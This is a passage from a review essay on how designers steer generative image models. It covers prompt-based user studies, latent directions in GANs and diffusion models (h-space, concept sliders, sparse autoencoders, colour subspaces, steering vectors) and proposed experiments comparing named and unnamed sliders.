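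The participants came from the general public and were copying faces. Copying has a correct answer, so it tests whether people can use a control deliberately, but not whether the control gives them ideas.

### Designers who steer with text

Most designers now control image models by typing prompts. Cavallin and Spagnol (2026), in *When Designers Sweat*, observed 16 professional designers who had used AI tools for at least six months. Each had an hour to design an immersion blender and deliver three pictures of it: a general view, a technical detail and a hand using it. They worked with their usual tools, including ChatGPT, Midjourney and Adobe Firefly, while software recorded their screens. Three design professors then scored the concepts from 1 to 5 on nine criteria.

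Cavallin and Spagnol counted "communication loops", in which a designer repeatedly rewrites a prompt to get the desired result. These occurred only when designers generated images, not when they discussed ideas with a chatbot. Designers with at most one loop averaged 4.0 or higher, and those with four or more averaged 3.1.

The link between loops and scores is weaker than the averages suggest. The four designers with no loops scored 5.0, 4.1, 3.6 and 3.2. The lowest scorer, at 2.9, had at least five loops but was also using a free image tool that couldn't carry a picture from one request to the next. A poor tool could cause both the loops and the low score, and 16 people are too few to separate its effect from that of the loops.

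Several designers complained that they could not keep the blender the same from one view to the next. A latent direction is meant to change one thing while holding the rest fixed, so a readable control might well have saved some of the rewriting. None of the designers had such a control, and a GAN would first have to learn to draw the same blender from several angles.

In *Balancing Automation With Designerly Autonomy*, Süner-Pla-Cerdà (2026) reports similar trouble in a wider group. Students on a design course collected 105 questionnaires from designers and design students, documented 34 examples of work with AI tools, and held 18 interviews. The main difficulty was communicating intent. Some designers had one AI system write prompts for another, or moved pictures between several programs to make one change. Süner-Pla-Cerdà describes this work as a laborious "translation" task.

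The difficulty depended on the stage of the project. Early on, designers welcomed ambiguous results as a source of ideas, as the apprentices did. Once they had a clear design in mind, they needed precise control. They wanted a way to edit details and familiar features such as layers and a large central workspace. They also preferred a conversation to a single prompt. So designers want readable controls alongside language, at least when they refine a design. The study did not test whether having these would improve their work.

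Generated images can also lack the qualities requested in their prompts. In *Prompting for products*, Chong, Lo and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people to design bicycles that were feasible, novel and attractive. Nine of them had never used an image generator. Participants had 30 minutes with Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a platform where they could generate whole images or edit part of one. Ten other people then rated the bicycles.

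In a study by Chong and colleagues, participants who asked for feasibility more often in their whole-image prompts got bicycles that raters found more feasible (rank correlation 0.6). The corresponding correlations for novelty and attractiveness were only 0.3 and not significant. Participants who asked for novelty more often also tended to get less attractive bicycles ($-0.6$). The study tested many correlations on 15 people, so some may be due to chance. Still, the results suggest that typing "novel" gives designers only weak control over novelty, much as a slider labelled "inviting" may actually control greenery.

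The way people worked also fits the worry that words narrow a search. After an average of four whole-image prompts, they picked one image and began editing parts of it. Nobody went back to generating whole images except to start a new design. Chong and colleagues mention design fixation, the tendency to stick with an early idea, but note that the platform made going back complicated.

### Named dimensions added to a prompt

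Some recent tools keep the text-to-image model and add readable controls. In *DesignWeaver*, Tao, Liang and colleagues (2025) organise product prompts around named design dimensions to give novices the vocabulary that experts use. People found it easier to turn ideas into prompts, explore the design space and refine a concept than with a baseline tool. The researchers also measured the images and found that they varied more in meaning, which makes this better evidence than ratings alone.

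*Brief2Design* (2026) found less benefit from a similar idea in graphic design. The system extracts the requirements from a client's brief, lets the designer explore individual elements and then combines them. The 12 participants tried a broader range of prompts with Brief2Design than with a chat tool, and valued its help in clarifying the requirements. But their images were no more diverse, they took longer before generating anything, and fewer of them finished when time was short. Trials therefore need to measure the diversity of the images as well as the prompts.

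Atelier, an image editor presented in *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (Amin, Dutoit and colleagues, 2026), is the closest recent test of who should choose the controls. A user types an aim, such as making a photograph more dramatic, and a model uses the image and the text to propose ordinary editing controls with starting values. The user can then adjust, remove or reuse them. Before building Atelier, the team interviewed eight practitioners. One said, "I think in feelings", and others also described starting from an effect and translating it into brightness or contrast later.

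Twelve image-editing practitioners worked with AI-proposed controls and with controls they had set up themselves. They strongly preferred the proposed controls and said these helped them explore. Although they changed the proposals substantially, they felt significantly less in control when using them, and in interviews they said they had little insight into why the system had chosen those controls and values. Amin and colleagues conclude that letting users adjust a system's interpretation does not necessarily make it legible.

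This result shows that designers can prefer a tool that makes them feel less in control. In the online ratings for generative.fashion, by contrast, a higher sense of control went along with a preference for the tool. For a GAN, the result suggests that naming a slider may not be enough if the designer can't tell why the system offers that slider or what the system left out.

Atelier compares two sets of familiar controls, and DesignWeaver and Brief2Design each compare a structured tool with a simpler one. Nobody seems to have compared the same latent directions with and without their names.

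### An experiment on the names alone

The comparison would be fairly easy to set up. Researchers could take one GAN trained on dresses and one set of directions, and build four versions of the same interface by combining named or numbered sliders with filmstrips or no pictures. Everything else, including speed, would stay the same. Each designer would use all four versions with different starting dresses, and researchers would rotate the order so that each version appeared equally often in each position.

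The first task would test prediction. The designer would look at an unfamiliar dress and a slider, then pick which of four pictures the slider will produce. The second would be a matching task like the one in *GANSlider*, where the researchers know the correct settings and can measure accuracy, time and early detours. Both tasks have right answers, so the results don't depend on whether people like the tool.

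The third task would be an open brief, in which designers first collect varied ideas and then refine one. Software could measure how different their early pictures are, and the logs would show whether they moved through the latent space in long jumps or small steps. Designers and customers would rate the final designs without knowing which version produced each one. A fifth condition would use a current image editor that can alter an existing dress on request, to check whether the sliders are worth having.

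The sample would have to be large. To detect a difference of $d_z$ standard deviations between paired scores, with an 80% chance of success at the 5% level, a study needs roughly

$$n = \left(\frac{2.8}{d_z}\right)^2$$

people. The lead of generative.fashion over Stable Diffusion corresponds to a $d_z$ of about 0.35, which calls for 64 people. If the names account for half of that lead, the number rises to 256. Recruiting that many fashion designers would be difficult, so the researchers would probably have to rely on the first two tasks, where each person can do many short trials and the measurements are less noisy.

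If names helped designers only when there were no filmstrips, filmstrips could replace names, which would support the view that designers can learn directions by looking. If names helped with or without filmstrips, labelling would be worth the effort. The answer may differ between attributes, since crowdworkers recognised words for colour more reliably than words for form.

The test should include a direction that works on fitted dresses but fails on wrap dresses, because a readable name that helps designers with fitted dresses could mislead them on wrap dresses. A designer who reads "sleeve length" may trust the slider and keep pulling it on a wrap dress, while one who sees only "slider 3" may try it, notice the problem and move on.

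## Does the readable latent space survive in diffusion models?

Most image generators that designers now use are diffusion models, including Stable Diffusion, which the fashion apprentices tried. *One-Step is Enough* (2024) attributes this partly to diffusion models training more stably than GANs, which let developers scale them up to internet-sized collections of captioned pictures. The images are more varied as a result, but designers no longer have a list of 512 numbers to adjust. *SliderSpace* names two advantages that GANs have over diffusion models: their edits are continuous and combine well, and their attributes separate without special training.

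### How a diffusion model makes an image

During training, software adds random noise to a picture, and a network learns to predict that noise from the noisy picture, its caption and the noise level. To make a new picture, the software starts with pure noise and cleans it up, often in about 50 steps.

Write $x_t$ for the picture at step $t$, $\epsilon$ for the predicted noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ for the share of signal in the picture, which rises from almost 0 to almost 1 as $t$ counts down. At each step the software removes all the predicted noise to get a guess at the finished picture:

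$$\hat{x} = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

It then puts most of the noise back, which gives a slightly cleaner picture for the next step:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat{x} + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon$$

To save computation, Stable Diffusion and similar models run these steps on a compressed image with an eighth of the width and height, then enlarge the result with a decoder. A text encoder such as CLIP turns each word of the prompt into a list of numbers, which the network uses at every step.

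Many of these models use a U-Net, a network whose encoder layers shrink the picture to a small bottleneck and whose decoder layers enlarge it again. Skip connections carry information from each encoder layer to the matching decoder layer, bypassing the bottleneck. Newer models such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 use transformers, which don't have this bottleneck.

A designer looking for a latent space could therefore try the starting noise, the text embedding, the compressed image or the network's inner layers.

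### Schaerf's four properties

Schaerf (2025), in *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, argues that the idea of a single readable latent space is in danger of becoming a folk theory, a popular explanation that no longer matches how the models work. People formed the idea from GANs and variational autoencoders, and it takes four properties for granted:

- **Density:** any point in the space gives a sensible image.
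- **Smoothness:** a small move gives a similar image.
- **Organisation:** images that look alike lie close together, with mixtures of them in between.
- **Relevance:** a change in the space noticeably changes the output.

Schaerf tested the candidates by adding noise to them or replacing their values, and judged the results by eye.

| Candidate | Density | Smoothness | Organisation | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
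| Starting noise | yes | partial | none | composition only |
| Text embedding | fairly good | fairly good | not visual | strong |
| Compressed image | no | no | none | "purely arbitrary" |

The text embedding comes closest to a readable latent space. But when Schaerf interpolated between the prompts for a dog and for an astronomer riding a horse, the result was the interior of a room. A designer who tried to blend two jackets by blending their prompts might also get an unrelated image.

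The inner layers are harder to score because their values change at every step, so each step has its own latent space. The values also form grids, with each cell mostly describing one part of the picture. In Stable Diffusion, one inner layer holds 1,280 grids of 16×16 numbers, or 327,680 numbers, compared with 512 in StyleGAN's $w$.

### Swapping one layer between two images

To find out what the inner layers of several models do, Schaerf tested each layer by generating two images in parallel and, at every step, replacing the layer's activity in the first image with its activity in the second. No layer determined the whole image, but in nearly all the models some layers set its structure, others its content, and others its colours and surface detail.

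Schaerf, Alfarano and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Style and Content Transfer by Leveraging U-Net Skip Connections*, describe the Stable Diffusion part in more detail. They swapped the skip connections in groups of three. Moving one group from a picture of an elephant into the generation of a zebra produced an image with the elephant's outline and savannah but the zebra's stripes and colours. Swapping another group produced random distortions, and swapping the group closest to the image itself had an effect like crudely blending pixels. Swaps in the first half of the generation process set the foreground content, while swaps in the second half set the background.

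The important layers are late in the encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2, in the bottleneck and early decoder in Stable Diffusion XL, and in the decoder in Kandinsky. A toolmaker who built a control on one model's layers would have to search for the important layers again after switching models.

This is good evidence against a single space that determines the whole image. But specialised layers are not new, because StyleGAN's early layers also set form and its late layers set colour. Diffusion models lack the compact code that feeds all of StyleGAN's layers. The swaps also replace a layer's activity completely, so they show what the layer carries but not whether it contains a direction for sleeve length.

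### Directions in the bottleneck

Several groups have found such directions in the bottleneck of the U-Net, called h-space. Researchers usually edit there with a method that Kwon, Jeong and Uh introduced in 2022, and *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) still builds on it. The method adds a direction to the bottleneck's values, which changes the predicted noise. It uses the changed prediction only to compute the guess $\hat{x}$, and uses the original prediction to add noise back.

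The formulas above show why. Suppose $\bar\alpha$ is 0.50 at one step and 0.52 at the next, and the edit changes the predicted noise by $\Delta$. If the software used the changed noise in both places, the picture would change by

$$-\sqrt{0.52}\,\Delta + \sqrt{0.48}\,\Delta = -0.721\Delta + 0.693\Delta = -0.028\Delta$$

so the two changes almost cancel. Using it only in the guess leaves $-0.721\Delta$, about 25 times as much. The software makes these edits in the early steps, when the model settles the broad content. It leaves the middle steps alone and adds a little fresh noise in the last ones.

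Designers can edit photographs the same way. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* runs the process in reverse to turn a photograph into noise, then regenerates it with the bottleneck changed, much as a GAN user would first invert the photograph. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) shows that latent arithmetic also works in diffusion models, where adding a difference vector between bottleneck values puts a smile on a face. It also notes that h-space determines most of the high-level content but doesn't completely specify the image.

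In Stable Diffusion, by contrast, Schaerf and colleagues found that swapping the whole bottleneck had an almost imperceptible effect. They note that the earlier successes came mostly from models trained without text on one kind of picture, such as celebrity portraits. In a model that makes many kinds of pictures from prompts, other parts of the network probably carry the content. The finding doesn't extend to every text-to-image model, because Schaerf places some of Stable Diffusion XL's most important layers in the bottleneck.

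*Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) reports that in Stable Diffusion's family of models, works by different artists form separate clusters in h-space, and that the clusters stay apart as noise increases. This seems to disagree with the swap result, but both can be true because the clusters show that the bottleneck registers an artist's style, while a swap tests whether changing the bottleneck changes the picture.

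For designers, the closest application is *ColorwAI* (2024), which uses both GANs and diffusion models to produce colourways (versions of one textile design in different colours). One of the diffusion methods it discusses, Boundary Diffusion, finds its directions much as InterFaceGAN does. According to *ColorwAI*, whether diffusion models have a suitable latent space is still under discussion.

### Sliders made from small weight changes

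Another approach leaves the latent spaces alone and changes the model's weights. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, train a small add-on for each attribute. If a layer has the weight table $W_0$, the slider changes it to

$$W = W_0 + \alpha BA$$

where $\alpha$ is the slider's position, and $B$ and $A$ are a tall, thin table and a short, wide one. For a layer with 1,280 inputs and 1,280 outputs, $W_0$ has about 1.6 million numbers. With four columns in $B$ and four rows in $A$, the add-on has 10,240. Add-ons of this kind are the LoRA weights (short for low-rank adaptation) that many current interfaces adjust.

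To train a sleeve slider, the designer would write a neutral prompt $c$ ("a dress") and two opposites, $c_+$ ("long sleeves") and $c_-$ ("short sleeves"). The add-on learns to make the model predict this noise:

$$\epsilon(c) + \eta \sum_{p} \big[\epsilon(c_+, p) - \epsilon(c_-, p)\big]$$

Here $\eta$ sets the strength, and $p$ runs through attributes that should stay the same, such as "floral" and "plain". Each difference compares two dresses with the same print, so the print should drop out. In a test of an age slider on 2,500 images, race or gender also changed in 10% of images with this method and in 36% without the list of protected attributes. As with InterFaceGAN's subtraction, someone has to think of the side effect beforehand.

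Designers can also train a slider on pairs of pictures instead of words. Gandikota and colleagues did this to copy controls from StyleGAN to Stable Diffusion XL. They found StyleGAN channels that changed the cheekbones, the width of one side of the face and the distance between the eyes, made before-and-after pictures with them, and trained sliders on those pictures. The evidence is a set of examples, but it suggests that a fashion house with a well-understood GAN could keep its controls after switching to a diffusion model.

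People judged two of the sliders. Raters found distorted hands in 62% of 150 pictures from Stable Diffusion XL, and in 22% of 150 made with a slider for better hands. In a separate test, most raters found the picture made with a "repair" slider more realistic in 80% of 250 pairs. But these sliders correct faults of a 2023 model, and the raters saw only finished pictures, so neither test shows whether people can predict what a slider will do.

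*SliderSpace* applies the idea behind GANSpace to this kind of add-on. For one prompt, such as "toy", it generates about 5,000 images, encodes them with CLIP and finds the strongest PCA directions $v_i$. It then trains one add-on per direction, so that the change in the image's encoding, $\Delta\phi_i$, points the same way as $v_i$:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_i \big[1 - \cos(\Delta\phi_i, v_i)\big]$$

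Finding 64 sliders takes almost two hours on a data-centre graphics card, and a language model then names them from example pictures. Sliders for "person" also worked on "police", "athlete" and even "dog".

Crowdworkers compared grids of nine pictures, each made with three random sliders, to grids from other methods. The table gives the share of comparisons that *SliderSpace* won.

| Compared with | More diverse | More useful |
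|---|---|---|
| Fast version of Stable Diffusion XL | 72% | 66% |
| Full Stable Diffusion XL | 65% | 61% |
| Prompts naming real artists | 54% | 63% |
| Generic art prompts | 87% | 88% |

The last two rows are for sliders that vary artistic style. Software moved the sliders in all these tests, so the results support *SliderSpace* more as a source of ideas than as a set of controls. The axes also come from CLIP, so they describe how the model's pictures vary as measured by CLIP and don't show that the diffusion model itself contains a space with those axes.

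Sliders trained on words can also fail to make the change they are named for. *Measured Sliders* tested controls for the direction of light in Stable Diffusion XL on 553 prompts. As the slider moved, Concept Sliders changed the light steadily in the correct direction in 34% of cases, and four other versions did so in 18% to 26%. A slider trained on a measurement of the light did so in 99%. The test favours that slider because it uses the measurement the slider was trained on, the right half's brightness minus the left half's. Even so, a designer who asks for light from the right would expect the right half to get brighter.

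### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders look for directions inside the network without starting from a word. A layer's activity at one spot in the picture is a long list of numbers $h$. The autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions $d_i$ and rewrites each list as a sum of a few of them:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant and most of the $z_i$ are zero. Ideally, each direction, or feature, then responds to one recognisable thing, such as lace.

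In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 150 of these autoencoders on two transformer-based image generators. To find the feature for a phrase, they collected the 64 image patches that activate each feature most strongly, one from each of 64 images, and encoded them with SigLIP 2, a model similar to CLIP. The average encoding $v_i$ represents feature $i$.

Searching directly for "red dress" can return a feature for dresses instead of redness. Suppose a dress feature has the encoding $(1, 0)$, a redness feature $(0, 1)$, and the phrase "red dress" $(0.8, 0.6)$. The dress feature scores higher, 0.8 against 0.6. If the software first subtracts the encoding of "dress", $(1, 0)$, the phrase becomes $(-0.2, 0.6)$ and the redness feature scores higher, 0.6 against -0.2. The software then adds the redness feature's direction to the layer, but only where the dress is.

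Xu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 cases covering colour, material, pattern, local appearance and shape. A single feature achieved up to 86% of the improvement from a reference method that also had access to the model's activity for the desired result. Subtracting the plain object improved the edits on average but didn't consistently protect the rest of the picture. In one example, doubling the strength of the edit brought the dress no closer to the target and nearly doubled the changes outside the dress.

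These figures are probably optimistic because the software picked the best strength for each case afterwards, and SigLIP 2 both chose the features and scored the results. No people rated the edits. Xu and colleagues also stress that an interpretable feature may not control the picture when someone changes it.

The same tool may be more useful for showing what a model cannot make. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one with 32,000 concepts on the encodings of a separate vision model. They took real photographs with captions, generated new pictures from the captions, and compared how strongly each concept appeared in the two sets. If $m$ is its average strength in the real photographs and $m'$ in the generated ones, the score is

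$$\delta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(m' - m)}}$$

A score of 0.5 means the concept is equally strong in photographs and generated pictures. If its strength averages 3.0 in photographs and 0.5 in generated pictures, $\delta$ is 0.08, below the 0.1 cut-off for suppressed concepts. Among four older generators, suppressed concepts included bird feeders and the white space on documents, and exaggerated ones included palm trees and wood-grain backgrounds.

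This comparison is finer than the one Bau and colleagues made for GANs, and nobody had to list the concepts in advance. A fashion house could run it on its own catalogue to find out whether a generator underrepresents asymmetric hems, for example, if the vision model can distinguish them.

### Colour in the compressed image

The strongest evidence against Schaerf's scores concerns the compressed image. In *The Latent Color Subspace*, Pach, Bader and colleagues (2026) encoded 400 solid-colour pictures with FLUX's compressor and applied PCA. Three directions accounted for all the variation. The first runs from dark to light. The other two form a circle of hues, and distance from the centre gives the saturation.

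The whole shape resembles two cones joined at their bases, with black and white at the tips. Pach and colleagues use it to translate between positions and colours. If a point lies at distance $r$ from the black-white axis and has lightness $l$ between 0 and 1, its saturation is

$$s = \frac{r}{R\,(1 - |2l - 1|)}$$

where $R$ is the radius at the widest part. With $R = 1$, a colour of medium lightness can be up to 1 from the axis, but one with $l = 0.75$ can be only 0.5 away. A pale colour at distance 0.25 is therefore half saturated.

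To recolour an object, the software shifts the matching part of the compressed image towards the target colour at about the ninth of 50 steps, without extra training. Shifting too late can make the colour look like a thin film over the object. On a standard test, FLUX produced the right colour 9% of the time when the prompt named no colour, 72% when the software shifted the whole image, and 79% when the prompt named the colour.

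The shift is more useful for exact shades. Across 51 precise colours on 20 kinds of object, shifting the object's colour gave an average hue error of 14 degrees, compared with 30 when the prompt named the colour. Saturation was still off by 37 percentage points with the shift and 43 with the prompt. The shift also kept the object's shape better. A fashion designer matching a fabric swatch would probably prefer it to any wording of the prompt.

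Schaerf's claim that the compressed space "is neither dense, smooth, nor organized" and that its relevance to the image is arbitrary is too strong for colour. Pach and colleagues found similar patterns in the compressors of Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image, and changing the position in the compressed space changes the picture predictably.

But the conflict is fairly narrow. Schaerf uses "organisation" to mean that whole images which look alike lie close together, with mixtures in between. Pach and colleagues show only that each patch's colour has an orderly place. Schaerf compares the compressed image to a JPEG, which also stores brightness and colour separately but would not be expected to have a direction that changes sleeves. Solid colours unsurprisingly need only three directions, since three numbers specify a colour. The simple shape and the success on real objects are more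 informative.

### The same idea outside diffusion models

Some newer systems generate images with the same kind of network that writes text, one piece at a time. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, found directions in three of these. Researchers on language models call such a direction a steering vector. To make one, Zeng and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of sentences such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", and averaged the differences in a layer's activity:

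$$v = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} (h_i^+ - h_i^-)$$

Adding $\alpha v$ to the layer while the model generated an image made the people in it look happier. In the model where this worked best, directions from sentences had 84% of the effect of directions from pictures. Directions for age, size and colour also carried over from text to images, but those for left and right did not. A language model judged which pictures had changed, and it agreed moderately well with human raters (Cohen's kappa 0.62).

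A direction for formal as opposed to colloquial writing also made the people and rooms in pictures look more formal. Directions like this might provide controls for connotations such as "formal" that no classifier covers, but designers would need to rate the clothes to show whether they look formal in the right way.

### What designers can use in late 2026

The survey of 51 interfaces found that most tools still rely on prompts and reference images, but research on sliders is very active. *SliderEdit++* (2026) describes sliders that change the model's weights, its text embedding, or the velocity field, which models like FLUX predict instead of noise. Almost all of these sliders control the strength of an edit that the user has already described in words.

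Serrano-Lozano and colleagues, some of whom work at Adobe, compared Adobe's commercial slider, Firefly Tune, with six research sliders. Firefly Tune had the best score for image quality, but people preferred it in only about half of the comparisons, and its steps were the least even of the seven. On one measure of how often the image moves backwards, where lower is better, it scored 0.488 and the researchers' slider scored 0.016. Firefly Tune did best on another measure.

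Other tools, such as Atelier, offer ordinary controls such as brightness instead of latent directions. Amin and colleagues interviewed practitioners for Atelier, and one wanted the type of control to depend on the task, such as a colour picker for skin and a slider for turning day into night. Another wanted such controls only in addition to the familiar ones. Ordinary controls keep the same meaning in every picture, but adjusting brightness and contrast can't make changes such as lengthening a sleeve.

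Designers who work with 3D models have a similar option. In an exploratory study for *SemanticSlider3D* (2026), participants said variations along a slider gave them unexpected ideas. But they could only accept or reject what the system made. The researchers suggest letting users adjust a variation by hand to show what, say, 50% should look like.

Designers also need a copy of the model to use directions in its inner layers, sparse autoencoders or weight changes. On a closed commercial service, they get only the controls that the company provides.

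### Experiments that would settle it

Schaerf's claim and the designer's problem need different tests. Schaerf's claim is that no single space determines the image. The layer swaps could test this with numbers in place of judgements by eye. Let $D$ measure how different two pictures look, $x_O$ be the original, $x_E$ the other picture, and $x_S$ the original after the swap. The share of the difference that the swapped layer carries is

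$$1 - \frac{D(x_S, x_E)}{D(x_O, x_E)}$$

If two pictures differ by 0.8, and the first still differs from the second by 0.6 after the swap, the layer carries 25% of the difference. Swapping $w$ in StyleGAN would give nearly 100%. If no layer of any current diffusion model came close, even when swapped at every step, Schaerf would be right about the single space.

Extending the car-wheel test proposed earlier could show whether readable controls work as well for designers without that space. Researchers would train a StyleGAN and a diffusion model on the same wheels and use the same before-and-after examples of a wider spoke for both. They would then build a latent direction in the GAN, and an h-space direction, a weight slider and a sparse feature in the diffusion model. They would score all four for control and side effects, as before.

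Designers would also try to predict how each slider changes a new wheel. If they predicted the weight slider's effect as well as the GAN direction's, they would lose little control without the single latent space. They might still miss it when browsing, because a weight slider covers one attribute that somebody chose to train, while a GAN's latent space lets them explore everything between two designs.
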